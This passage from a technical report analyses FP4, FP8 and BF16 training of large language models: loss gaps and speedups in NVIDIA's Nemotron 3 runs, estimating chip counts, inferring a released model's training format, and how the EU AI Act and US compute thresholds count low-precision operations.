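- the latent projections, which shrink each token's representation before it reaches the experts, because using BF16 there cost almost no time
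- the extra layers that learn to predict more than one token ahead

NVIDIA took checkpoints from the Ultra run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second Ultra in BF16. On average, the loss of the NVFP4 run was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 branches. In the branches from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap grew from 0.27% and 0.28% at the start to 0.33% and 0.34% at the end, so it might have been larger against a full BF16 run. In the branch from 16 trillion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.03%, but only because training was diverging in both versions by then. FP4 probably didn't cause the instability, since the BF16 branch diverged in the same way.

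The gap seems to shrink as models grow. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports a gap of less than 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and less than 0.6% for one with 8 billion.

By the end of Nemotron 3 Super's training, 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero. In a test on the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano, training in NVFP4 for 1 trillion tokens produced about three times as many zero gradients as training in BF16. A BF16 run reached roughly that number only after 10 trillion tokens. NVIDIA found that NVFP4 was rounding tiny gradients to zero.

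### All layers in FP4

FP4 would speed up training considerably more if developers didn't have to keep some layers in wider formats. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues tested whether better rounding would allow this in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026). They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active, on up to 1 trillion tokens.

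Their "Mosaic" recipe replaces stochastic rounding with a combination of random rotations and a correction for each block, which also keeps the average right but has smaller errors. For weights and activations, the software tries two scaling factors per block and keeps the better one. The recipe also applies larger Hadamard transforms to both matrix multiplications in the backward pass and returns to one-dimensional weight blocks.

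With the last 15% of layers in BF16, the dense model's final loss was less than 1.2% above that of its BF16 counterpart, and the mixture-of-experts model's was less than 0.81% above. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. Three repeats of the older recipe differed by at most about 0.06%, so the improvement is probably real. But with every layer in NVFP4, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the newer recipe.

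Short tests can easily miss this. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. A successful FP4 run of 100 or 200 billion tokens is therefore weak evidence that a developer could have trained a frontier model with every layer in FP4.

### How much the wider layers limit speed

Suppose a training step takes one unit of time in BF16, and a share f of its operations can run r times as fast in FP4. Those operations then take f/r, and the rest still take 1 − f. The speedup is

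speedup = 1 / (f/r + 1 − f)

With f = 0.85 and r = 4, as on a B200, the step takes 0.2125 + 0.15 = 0.3625 units, a speedup of about 2.8. On Rubin, where r = 8.75, the speedup is about 4.0. Even an infinitely fast FP4 unit would give a speedup of only 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7.

The 0.85 comes from NVIDIA's rule of keeping 15% of the layers in wider formats, and it is too high for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which also keeps parts of the other layers wide. The model's published dimensions allow a better estimate. A split of its 108 layers into 48 Mamba, 48 mixture-of-experts and 12 attention layers reproduces the stated total of 550 billion parameters, and gives these active parameters:

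| Part of the model | Active parameters, billions | Format outside the last 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30.2 | NVFP4 |
| Mamba input projections | 13.8 | NVFP4 |
| Mamba output projections | 6.4 | MXFP8 |
| Everything else | 4.5 | Almost all BF16 |

The experts and input projections add up to 44 billion parameters. If the last 16 layers have the same mix as the rest, about 37.5 billion of these are in NVFP4, or 68% of the active total. The attention calculation and the extra prediction layers lower the share a little further.

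| Assumption | B200 (r = 4) | B300 (r = 6) | Rubin (r = 8.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% in FP4, the rest in BF16 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| 68% in FP4, the rest in BF16 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 68% in FP4, 10% in FP8, the rest in BF16 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

On Rubin, the speedup depends heavily on the format of the layers kept in a wider format than FP4, because the chip's BF16 peak is so low. Keeping 15% of the operations in FP8 instead of BF16 would raise the speedup from 4.0 to 7.6.

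All of these are ceilings because they leave out scaling, casting, communication and memory traffic, and they assume that FP4 multiplications get as close to their peak as BF16 ones do. Pedersen and colleagues found that large NVFP4 multiplications on a GB200 were only about 3.4 times as fast as BF16 ones. With that ratio, the first ceiling for the B200 falls from 2.8 to 2.5.

### Measured speedups

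In NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*, Llama 3 8B reached 1,850 TFLOP/s per GPU in NVFP4, 1,547 in FP8 and 1,165 in BF16. NVFP4 was therefore 1.59 times as fast as BF16, but only 20% faster than FP8. The NVFP4 run kept the last four transformer blocks in BF16. Part of its gain over BF16 came from using less memory, which let each GPU process twice as many sequences at once.

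*Quartet II* (2026), which introduced the rounding method that Agrusa and colleagues later used, reports similar gains on a server with eight B200s. The gains rose with model size, from 1.48 at 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 at 11 billion.

Robert Hu's *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measured both speed and loss for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GB200s. It compared Hu's own software with Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's standard software for narrow formats. The loss gaps are from runs of 160 billion tokens.

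| Software and format | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup over BF16 | Training loss above BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1 | None |
| Transformer Engine, NVFP4, last four blocks in BF16 | 27,078 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| Transformer Engine, NVFP4 in all blocks | 27,622 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| Hu's software, NVFP4 in all blocks | 32,491 | 1.73 | 2.69% |
| Hu's software, MXFP4 with Hadamard transforms | 37,247 | 1.98 | 2.11% |
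| Hu's software, MXFP4 without them | 37,877 | 2.01 | 6.53% |

About 81% of this model's operations are in FP4 when all blocks use it, and about 71% when the last four don't. This limits the speedup to 2.6 times and 2.1 times, respectively. Transformer Engine reached 1.47 and 1.44 times, and Hu's fastest version reached 2.01 times.

Hu attributes the shortfall to scaling, casting and memory traffic, which also limit FP8. His software merges scaling and casting with the operations around them so that the values mostly stay on the chip.

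NVFP4 also delays packing because the factor for the whole matrix depends on its largest value. The chip can't finish packing any block until it has read the entire matrix, whereas in MXFP4 it can finish each block of 32 values as soon as it has read that block. This probably explains much of the speed difference between Hu's MXFP4 and NVFP4 versions.

Hu's loss figures are less certain than his timings because he trained each version only once. The MXFP4 model with Hadamard transforms had a higher training loss than the BF16 model but a slightly lower loss on a separate set of texts. Its training loss was also lower than that of his NVFP4 version, whereas NVIDIA found the reverse for the two formats, though the recipes differed in more than the format. His runs ended at 160 billion tokens, well before the point where the all-FP4 model of Agrusa and colleagues diverged.

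The safeguards can slow training substantially or hardly at all, depending on the software. In Hu's version, Hadamard transforms reduced speed by less than 2%. Leaving four blocks in BF16 also slowed Transformer Engine by 2%. By contrast, *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model on one GB200 ran 21% faster without Hadamard transforms and with its last 16 BF16 layers converted to FP4. That timing covers only the forward and backward passes. Including communication and optimiser work would make the percentage difference smaller.

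MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. In November 2025, NVIDIA made the first submissions that used FP4. On Llama 3.1 405B, performance per Blackwell GPU was 42% higher than in the previous round, but NVIDIA had also made other software improvements, so FP4 accounts for only part of the gain. The submissions ran their last few steps in FP8 to recover accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, NVIDIA also moved the attention multiplications from BF16 to FP8, which made the whole run 5% faster.

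NVIDIA also states that GB200s using NVFP4 trained the 405B model up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs using FP8. This speedup comes from both the newer chip and the change of format. The GB200's data-sheet peak in NVFP4 is about 5 times Hopper's in FP8, so the actual speedup was again well below the increase in peak throughput.

A reasonable starting assumption for chip counts is that FP4 trains a dense model on a B200 or GB200 about 1.6 times as fast as BF16. The hypothetical run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 6,400 GB200s in BF16 at 40% utilisation, and about 4,000 in FP4 with that speedup. Applying the same 40% to the FP4 peak gives 1,600, which is too low. An analyst using that peak would need to assume 16% utilisation to get 4,000.

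### Chip-hours for the FP4 runs

No one can yet check such a calculation against a large FP4 run. NVIDIA describes the architecture, number formats, data and training settings of Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in detail, but those descriptions don't include chip-hours, the number of chips or training speed. The paper on the 12-billion-parameter model doesn't give a running time, and Agrusa and colleagues don't report speeds.

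NVIDIA's model card dates Ultra to between December 2025 and April 2026, which gives a rough idea of when it was trained. If each chip achieved between 500 and 1,500 TFLOP/s, which is a guess, the run took between 1.2 and 3.7 million chip-hours. A 90-day run would then have used about 570 to 1,700 chips.

### Whether extra tokens would cancel the saving

A developer could make up for a higher final loss by training on more tokens, but that takes chip time. In NVIDIA's comparison of MXFP4 and NVFP4, training on 36% more tokens closed a loss gap of about one percentage point. If each point requires the same proportional increase, closing a gap of g points multiplies the number of tokens by roughly 1.36^g. The last column below shows NVIDIA's measured speedup of 1.59 divided by that factor.

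| Model | Loss above BF16 | Extra tokens to close the gap | Speedup left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | 1.5% | 59% | 1.0 |
| 8B, Mosaic recipe | 1.2% | 45% | 1.1 |
| 30B with 3B active, Mosaic recipe | 0.81% | 28% | 1.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.4% | 13% | 1.4 |

On these figures, a gap of 1.5% would cancel the saving, while Ultra would keep most of it. But the estimate of how many extra tokens are needed to close a gap comes from one 8-billion-parameter model at around 1 trillion tokens. The number is probably higher in longer runs, where each additional token improves the model less. If Ultra needed twice as many extra tokens as estimated, it would need about 28% more tokens in total and would still be ahead of BF16 by a factor of 1.2.

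The case for FP4 over FP8 is weaker. FP4 was only 20% faster than FP8 in NVIDIA's test, so a loss gap of about 0.6% relative to FP8 would cancel the advantage. The 12-billion-parameter model, whose loss gap was 1.5%, would have taken less time to train to the same loss in FP8.

Switching to a wider format near the end of training is a better remedy for the loss gap than training on extra tokens. When NVIDIA moved the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of its training, the loss matched that of the FP8 model. Switching only the forward pass put about 6% of all operations in BF16 and reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. If the FP4 part has a speedup of 1.59, the overall speedup would be 1.44 with the full switch and 1.54 with the partial one.

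A developer may also decide that the gap isn't worth closing. NVIDIA tried moving Nemotron 3 Super to MXFP8 at 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no test score improved consistently, so the company kept the NVFP4 version. Such tests may not be sensitive enough to show whether the gap matters, though. When Agrusa and colleagues trained each model three times, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% to 10%, depending on the model, which could easily hide the effect of a 1% difference in loss.

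Extra tokens need no separate correction in a chip count, because D already includes every token the developer trained on. If a run switched formats late, for example by using FP4 for 82% of its tokens and BF16 for the rest, the analyst should calculate the chip-hours for each part and add them.

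## Finding out which format a released model was trained in

An analyst has to know the training format to choose the right speedup. Developers usually state the format of the published weights, but they choose this release format to suit the people who will run the model. It can be wider or narrower than the training format.

| Model | Pretraining format | Format of the published weights |
|---|---|---|
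| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mostly NVFP4 | Base model in BF16, post-trained model in BF16 and NVFP4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Almost certainly FP8 | Base model mostly in FP8, post-trained model in FP4 and FP8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | BF16 | 4-bit integers for the experts, BF16 for the rest |

NVIDIA put "BF16" in the name of Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model (the model after pretraining but before post-training), although the model card also mentions the NVFP4 training recipe. An analyst who assumed from the name that the model was trained in BF16 would overestimate the chip count by a factor of 1.4 to 2, if the FP4 speedups measured on smaller models apply.

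Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking invites the opposite mistake. Moonshot pretrained it with BF16 multiplications and converted the experts to 4-bit integers only during post-training.

### Quantization-aware training

Moonshot and DeepSeek both used quantization-aware training (QAT) to prepare their models for 4-bit release. Quantization means rounding values to a narrower format, and rounding a finished model to 4 bits can make it noticeably less accurate. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) explains that in QAT, developers add the rounding to the network before training or fine-tuning so that the model can adapt to it. The software often only simulates the narrow format and still multiplies in a wider one, as in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 run.

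Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Shadow Weights*, describe the usual procedure. For a single weight and a scaling factor of 1, it could go like this:

1. The optimiser keeps a full-precision "shadow" weight, say 1.22.
2. The software rounds it to the nearest FP4 value, 1, and uses that in the forward pass.
3. The backward pass works out how the 1 should change.
4. The optimiser applies the correction to the shadow weight, which moves to 1.24. The rounded weight is still 1.
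5. After a few more steps the shadow weight passes 1.25, and the rounded weight jumps to 1.5.

The true gradient is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change in the shadow weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged. The software therefore ignores the rounding in the backward pass, a trick called the straight-through estimator. When training ends, the developer releases the rounded weights.

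Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, distinguish quantization-aware training (QAT) that runs throughout pretraining from QAT that briefly adapts a finished model. The brief kind hardly affects a chip count, because most of the training computation has already been done.

### When DeepSeek-V4 used FP4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. On the model card, DeepSeek lists the base weights as "FP8 Mixed" and the post-trained weights as "FP4 + FP8 Mixed", with the experts in FP4 and most other parameters in FP8.

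DeepSeek (2026) states in its technical report that it introduced FP4 to V4 through QAT during post-training, after the model had seen all 33 trillion tokens. It applied FP4 to the expert weights and to one step of the attention calculation, in which a component called the indexer selects which earlier parts of a text each token should attend to. Some writers have wrongly concluded that the whole run was in FP4. CallSphere's *FP4 Training* (2026), a company blog post, calls V4 the first publicly described frontier model "trained substantially in FP4".

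The DeepSeek-V4 report's pretraining section doesn't name a number format. But DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's and calls it an "existing FP8 training framework". Together with the FP8 base weights, this makes FP8 pretraining almost certain.

Even during QAT, the experts' multiplications ran in FP8. The software rounded the FP32 master weights to MXFP4, then converted the results to FP8 for the multiplications. The conversion to FP8 loses nothing, because E4M3 has two more exponent bits and two more mantissa bits than FP4. The extra exponent bits are needed because each group of 32 FP4 weights has its own scaling factor, while a 128×128 block of FP8 weights shares one. For example, a stored 1.5 stands for 6 in a group with a factor of 4 and for 0.375 in a group with a factor of 1/4, and E4M3 can represent both exactly. If all the factors are powers of two, the conversion stays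 exact as long as the largest factor in a block is at most 2^14 (about 16,000) times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that its weights stayed within this limit.

DeepSeek used the FP4 weights directly during reinforcement learning, when the model generated answers to learn from. This made generation faster because the chips had less data to read from memory. It didn't raise the chips' peak because, according to DeepSeek, current hardware multiplies FP4 by FP8 at the same peak rate as FP8 by FP8. In theory, future chips could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently.

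An analyst who accepted the claim of FP4 training and applied the usual utilisation to the FP4 peak would estimate half the correct number of B200s, or a third of the correct number of B300s.

### What the weights could show

When a developer doesn't describe its training, an analyst might look for signs of the format in the weights themselves.

One possible sign of training in FP8 or FP4 is that each block of weights contains few distinct values. Apart from the scaling factor, E4M3 can represent only 253 different numbers, so a 128×128 block of weights rounded to FP8 has at most 253 distinct values among its 16,384 entries. A 16×16 block in NVFP4 has at most 15 among 256. Storing the rounded weights in BF16 wouldn't hide this, because the conversion can't create new distinct values. *NeuralZip* (2026), a paper on compressing models, found that ordinary BF16 weights use almost all the capacity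 of their seven mantissa bits and about three bits' worth of the exponent. Including the sign, that is about 11 bits per weight, equivalent to some 2,000 equally common values. Finding so few distinct values in a BF16 file would therefore be strong evidence that someone had rounded the weights, but they could have done so after training.

The scaling factors stored in FP8 and FP4 files also don't prove that a model was trained in those formats, because anyone can calculate them from finished BF16 weights. This is true even if the block size matches a known training recipe, such as DeepSeek's 128×128.

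A third possible clue is which layers the developer left in a wider format. A 4-bit release with its last 15% of layers in BF16 would fit NVIDIA's training recipe, but it would also fit ordinary compression of a finished model, since developers often leave sensitive layers uncompressed. If the developer publishes every layer in BF16, the file doesn't show which layers were wide during training.

### Why master weights hide the format

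Training in a narrow format usually leaves no coarse grid in the released weights, because the optimiser updates a master copy of the weights in FP32. The optimiser needs the extra precision because adjacent FP4 values near 1 are 0.5 apart, so rounding would erase an update of 0.001. The software makes a narrow copy for the multiplications and can discard it afterwards. For example, if a master weight is 1.2137 and the scaling factor is 1, the FP4 copy is 1. If the developer converts the master weight to BF16 for release, the published value is 1.2109375, which isn't on the FP4 grid.

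NVIDIA's procedure for Nemotron 3 Ultra would further blur any remaining pattern. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the company averaged checkpoints saved every 25 billion tokens over a stretch of 500 billion, then trained the averaged model on longer passages.

A subtler trace of QAT that might survive is a cluster of weights at the rounding boundaries. During QAT, a weight whose best value lies between two grid points can move back and forth across the boundary between them. *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training* (2022) found that a large fraction of the shadow weights in one layer of a 3-bit image model ended up right at these boundaries. Yang and Aamodt saw similar clustering in a 95-million-parameter language model with 2-bit weights, under three rounding methods. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce this clustering. Xu and colleagues found that the weights of a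 small Qwen model were spread almost evenly between the points of 3-, 4- and 8-bit grids.

BF16 has 64 times as many steps as FP4 over the same range, so master weights published in BF16 would preserve such spikes. But the evidence comes from small models trained in 2 or 3 bits, and the effect should be weaker in wider formats. Yang and Aamodt also propose a training method that removes the spikes and takes only about 4% longer. If a developer publishes only rounded weights, as DeepSeek did for V4's experts, outsiders can't look for spikes.

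The model's behaviour is no more informative, at least for FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues found that all but one of their FP8-trained models scored within the normal variation between 16-bit runs. A model that still works after being rounded to 8 bits was not necessarily trained in 8 bits either. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) points out that ordinary training often produces weights that tolerate such rounding.

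No one appears to have published a test that infers a model's training format from its weights. The closest published work detects the format a model is running in. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 online services that run gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with a BF16 reference. The 13 BF16 services averaged a similarity score of 99.7, and the six that used FP8 or a faster "Turbo" mode averaged 92.1. This comparison works because the testers can run the same weights in BF16. A comparable test of training format would need a second copy of the model trained in another format, and developers have published such comparisons only for much smaller models or for parts of a training run.

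Even the format a model is running in can be hard to detect from inside the model. *Do You Feel Dizzy?* (2026) asked models which precision they were running in, and an unmodified model did no better than chance. The paper describes precision in floating-point formats as "a property of the arithmetic, not of the weights". The same is largely true of the training format when the developer publishes master weights.

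### Epoch AI's survey of documents

Since the weights reveal so little, researchers have relied on documents. In May 2025, Epoch AI published a survey of 837 notable models released since 2008. Its software searched technical reports and code repositories for terms such as "fp16" and "dtype", and extracted 3,000 characters on either side of each match. GPT-4.1 then identified the format in each source and reconciled the results. Reports took priority over code because developers may have changed the code since training.

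The survey found a training format for 272 of the models, about a third. Epoch AI checked the method against 194 entries that staff had labelled by hand and found eight errors, mostly where the format had to be guessed from context.

The larger problem is that Epoch AI couldn't determine the format of many prominent recent models, because their developers now publish less about training. It also found that early adopters of a new format tend to develop unusually large models. The survey therefore probably underestimates how far new formats have spread among leading developers.

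FP16 and BF16 were each used in half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. Epoch AI projects that FP8 could become the standard by around 2028 if it follows the same pattern.

Epoch AI has since written in its database of chip sales that its "understanding" is that major labs now widely train in 8-bit formats. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) dates the database to January 2026. This statement is compatible with the survey's lower figure for FP8 because the survey gives every model equal weight, while the statement concerns only a few large developers. Epoch AI doesn't support the statement with a count, so FP8 is only a reasonable first guess for a large model released in 2026.

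### Evidence that narrows the choice

The type of chip can rule out some formats. An analyst can treat an A100 run as 16-bit when estimating speed, even if the software simulated a narrower format, and can rule out FP4 multiplications on an H100. A newer chip makes a narrower format possible but doesn't show that the developer used it. For example, the translation company DeepL has a cluster of 544 H100s, and the evidence that it trained in FP8 on them is the company's own account.

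A list of chips that can run a model doesn't show which chips trained it. NVIDIA lists the A100 and H100 as compatible with Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model, although neither can multiply in FP4. Many developers don't name the training chips. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40%. DeepSeek hasn't disclosed V4's training chips, though press reports suggest a mix of NVIDIA and Huawei hardware.

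The release date helps when the chips are unknown, because developers can't use hardware that supports a format before it ships, and large training runs take months. In an analysis of chip exports to China, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, wrote that some developers might use Blackwell's narrow formats in 2026, but that there was no evidence yet of anyone using them at scale. NVIDIA has since used them at scale for Nemotron 3, but FP4 pretraining is still unlikely for a large model released before 2026.

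Technical reports are the best evidence, provided the analyst checks what the format applied to. "FP4 training" can mean doing multiplications in FP4 throughout pretraining, which makes pretraining much faster. It can also mean simulating FP4 rounding in software or briefly adapting the model to FP4 at the end, neither of which makes pretraining much faster.

If two formats remain possible, the analyst can calculate the chip count for both, using measured speedups instead of peak FLOP/s. For the hypothetical 90-day run, the choice between BF16 and FP8 on H100s changes the count by a factor of about 1.4, which is no more than the usual gap between compute estimates made by different methods. On GB200s, the choice between BF16 and FP4 changes it by a factor of about 1.6.

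## Whether laws and scaling studies count low-precision operations equally

The training format changes how many chips a run needs, but 6ND gives the same number of operations in every format. Several laws set thresholds for AI models in operations, so regulators have to decide whether an FP4 multiplication counts as much as a BF16 one. Their decision could determine which rules apply to some models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. That figure leaves out attention and post-training, which probably bring the total above the threshold. If operations were weighted by their number of bits, with 16 bits as the standard, the model's FP8 pretraining would count for roughly half as much, and its total would stay well below the threshold.

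### The EU threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online copy of the law updated to 27 July. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

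The 10^25 threshold may still change, because Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary, for example to reflect "increased hardware efficiency". In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

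*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, and sets no bit width. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Neither document mentions integer arithmetic. A developer that trained with 8-bit integers could argue that its multiplications fall outside the definition, though the instruction to count "all operations" suggests they should be included.

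The guidelines let developers leave out recomputed activations, model evaluations and failed experiments, but developers must count the operations that generated private synthetic data, including any data they threw away. This rule matters more than it used to, because pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act and other stages have since grown, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers can generate text in a narrower format than they train in, as DeepSeek did with V4's FP4 weights, but under equal counting this doesn't change the total.

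### The Commission's two estimation methods

The European Commission describes two methods for estimating compute, but developers may use any method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could therefore be above or below the threshold.

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models, the guidelines give the approximation 6ND. In a footnote, a model counts as large if it has many more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in a passage. This appears to be a mistake, because the usual test, from Kaplan and colleagues, compares passage length with the model's width. A model with a billion parameters would meet the Commission's definition even with passages of a million tokens, although most of its compute would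 then go to attention, which 6ND leaves out.

The hardware-based method reverses the chip-hour formula to estimate compute from chip-hours. The guidelines apply it to an unnamed model that took 370,000 H100-hours. With a dense BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the guidelines don't specify which number format to use for the peak, or whether the peak should be dense. A developer that used the dense FP8 peak with the same 50% utilisation would report twice as much compute, an error far outside the 30% margin. The choice of format can therefore easily distort an estimate of the legal count, even though the count itself doesn't depend on precision.

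Utilisation is also undefined. The developer should use model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which excludes recomputation, because recomputation doesn't count towards training compute. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes it, so with full recomputation, using HFU would overstate compute by most of the permitted error.

The guidelines don't mention sparsity. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the developer performs, which suggests that it excludes multiplications skipped through 2:4 sparsity, but 6ND includes them.

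### American thresholds and industry guidance

The American thresholds are ten times as high. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but state legislators reused the number. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 computational operations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

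None of the three sets a bit width or gives a rule for sparsity or recomputation. Read plainly, they count every operation once, whatever its format. It is less clear whether recomputed operations count, since the chips do perform them during training.

The 2023 order also set a hardware threshold, but it did not specify a peak-FLOP convention, and the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on which one is used. The order covered any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. That is about 101,000 H100s at their peak in dense BF16, 50,500 in dense FP8 and 25,300 in sparse FP8. For Rubin GPUs, it would be 25,000 in dense BF16 and 2,000 in sparse FP4.

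The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, recommends counting operations much as the EU does. Its *Measuring Training Compute* treats all operations equally, including integer ones, on the grounds that the total number of operations mainly drives capabilities. It excludes recomputation and discarded versions of a model, and accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Its hardware-based method is cruder than the Commission's because it multiplies chip-days by peak speed without adjusting for utilisation. For a run at 40% utilisation, this gives 2.5 times the true figure, which is acceptable only as a first check.

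| Rule | Threshold, operations | Status | Does precision change the count? | Sparsity | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | 10^25 | Enforceable since August 2026 | No | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | No bit width set | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In effect since January 2026 | No bit width set | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
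| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed December 2025 | No bit width set | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | None | Voluntary | No | Not mentioned | Excluded |

### Effective parameters

If the number of operations is what drives capability, a model trained in FP4 should end up about as good as one trained with the same number of operations in BF16. Researchers have tested this with scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training data. The usual form, from the Chinchilla study, is

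L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Researchers fit the five constants to experiments.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that training in fewer bits has the same effect as shrinking the model. They replaced N with a smaller "effective" number of parameters:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

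The three values of P are the bits used for the weights, the activations, and the keys and values in attention. Each γ measures how sensitive that part of the model is to rounding. With plenty of bits, every bracket is close to 1 and the model keeps its full size, but the brackets shrink quickly when the number of bits gets low.

The team fitted this formula to 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They varied the precision of the three parts separately and together, mostly between 3 and 12 bits. The three effects were roughly independent, so the formula multiplies them. Rounding the weights to 3 bits still worked, but training often diverged with activations or attention at 3 bits.

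To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its bits:

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

At 16 bits this is the ordinary 6ND. With a fixed budget, halving P lets the developer double the parameters or the tokens, but each parameter is then worth less. The best P is therefore the one with the lowest cost per effective parameter, which is P divided by N_eff/N. The paper's fitted constants, including small offsets that the formula above omits, give these values when all three parts use the same precision:

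| Bits | N_eff / N | Bits spent per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 21 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 9.7 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 16.1 |

The best precision is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the size of the budget. By this estimate, training in 16 bits wastes hardware, while a 4-bit model would need about five times as many parameters to make up for the rounding. The team checked the prediction with larger models, of 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters, in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, and the best precision was again close to 7 or 8 bits.

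The result changes if the developer has already fixed the model's size. The developer then uses extra compute to train on more tokens or at higher precision, and the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute. A small model trained on a very large amount of text might do better in a wider number format.

The middle column can also be used to convert operations between formats. An 8-bit operation would be worth 0.83 of a full-precision one and a 4-bit operation 0.19, provided the developer rebalances parameters and tokens to suit the format. Weighting by bits would give 0.5 and 0.25. The column's figures therefore support counting FP8 operations nearly equally with full-precision ones and weighting FP4 operations roughly by bits.

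But the FP4 figure depends on how the team rounded. Their formula comes from simulated integer formats, with one scaling factor per activation matrix and rounding only in the forward pass. They warn that the constants depend on the model and data, and that changes to a model's design can recover much of the lost quality.

### Scaling results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies found that 4-bit operations can be worth much more. *QuEST* (2025) keeps the idea of effective parameters but fits a separate multiplier for each precision and rounding method. With *QuEST*'s rounding method, training stayed stable even with 1-bit weights and activations, and the best trade-off moved from 7 or 8 bits to about 4.

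*Quartet*, a 2025 paper on a method for training in MXFP4, separates two harmful effects of low precision, as Agrusa and colleagues describe. Rounding errors in the forward pass make each parameter less useful, and bias in the backward pass makes each token less useful. An FP4 run therefore has one discount on the parameter count N and another on the token count D, and a developer can reduce either by improving the corresponding pass.

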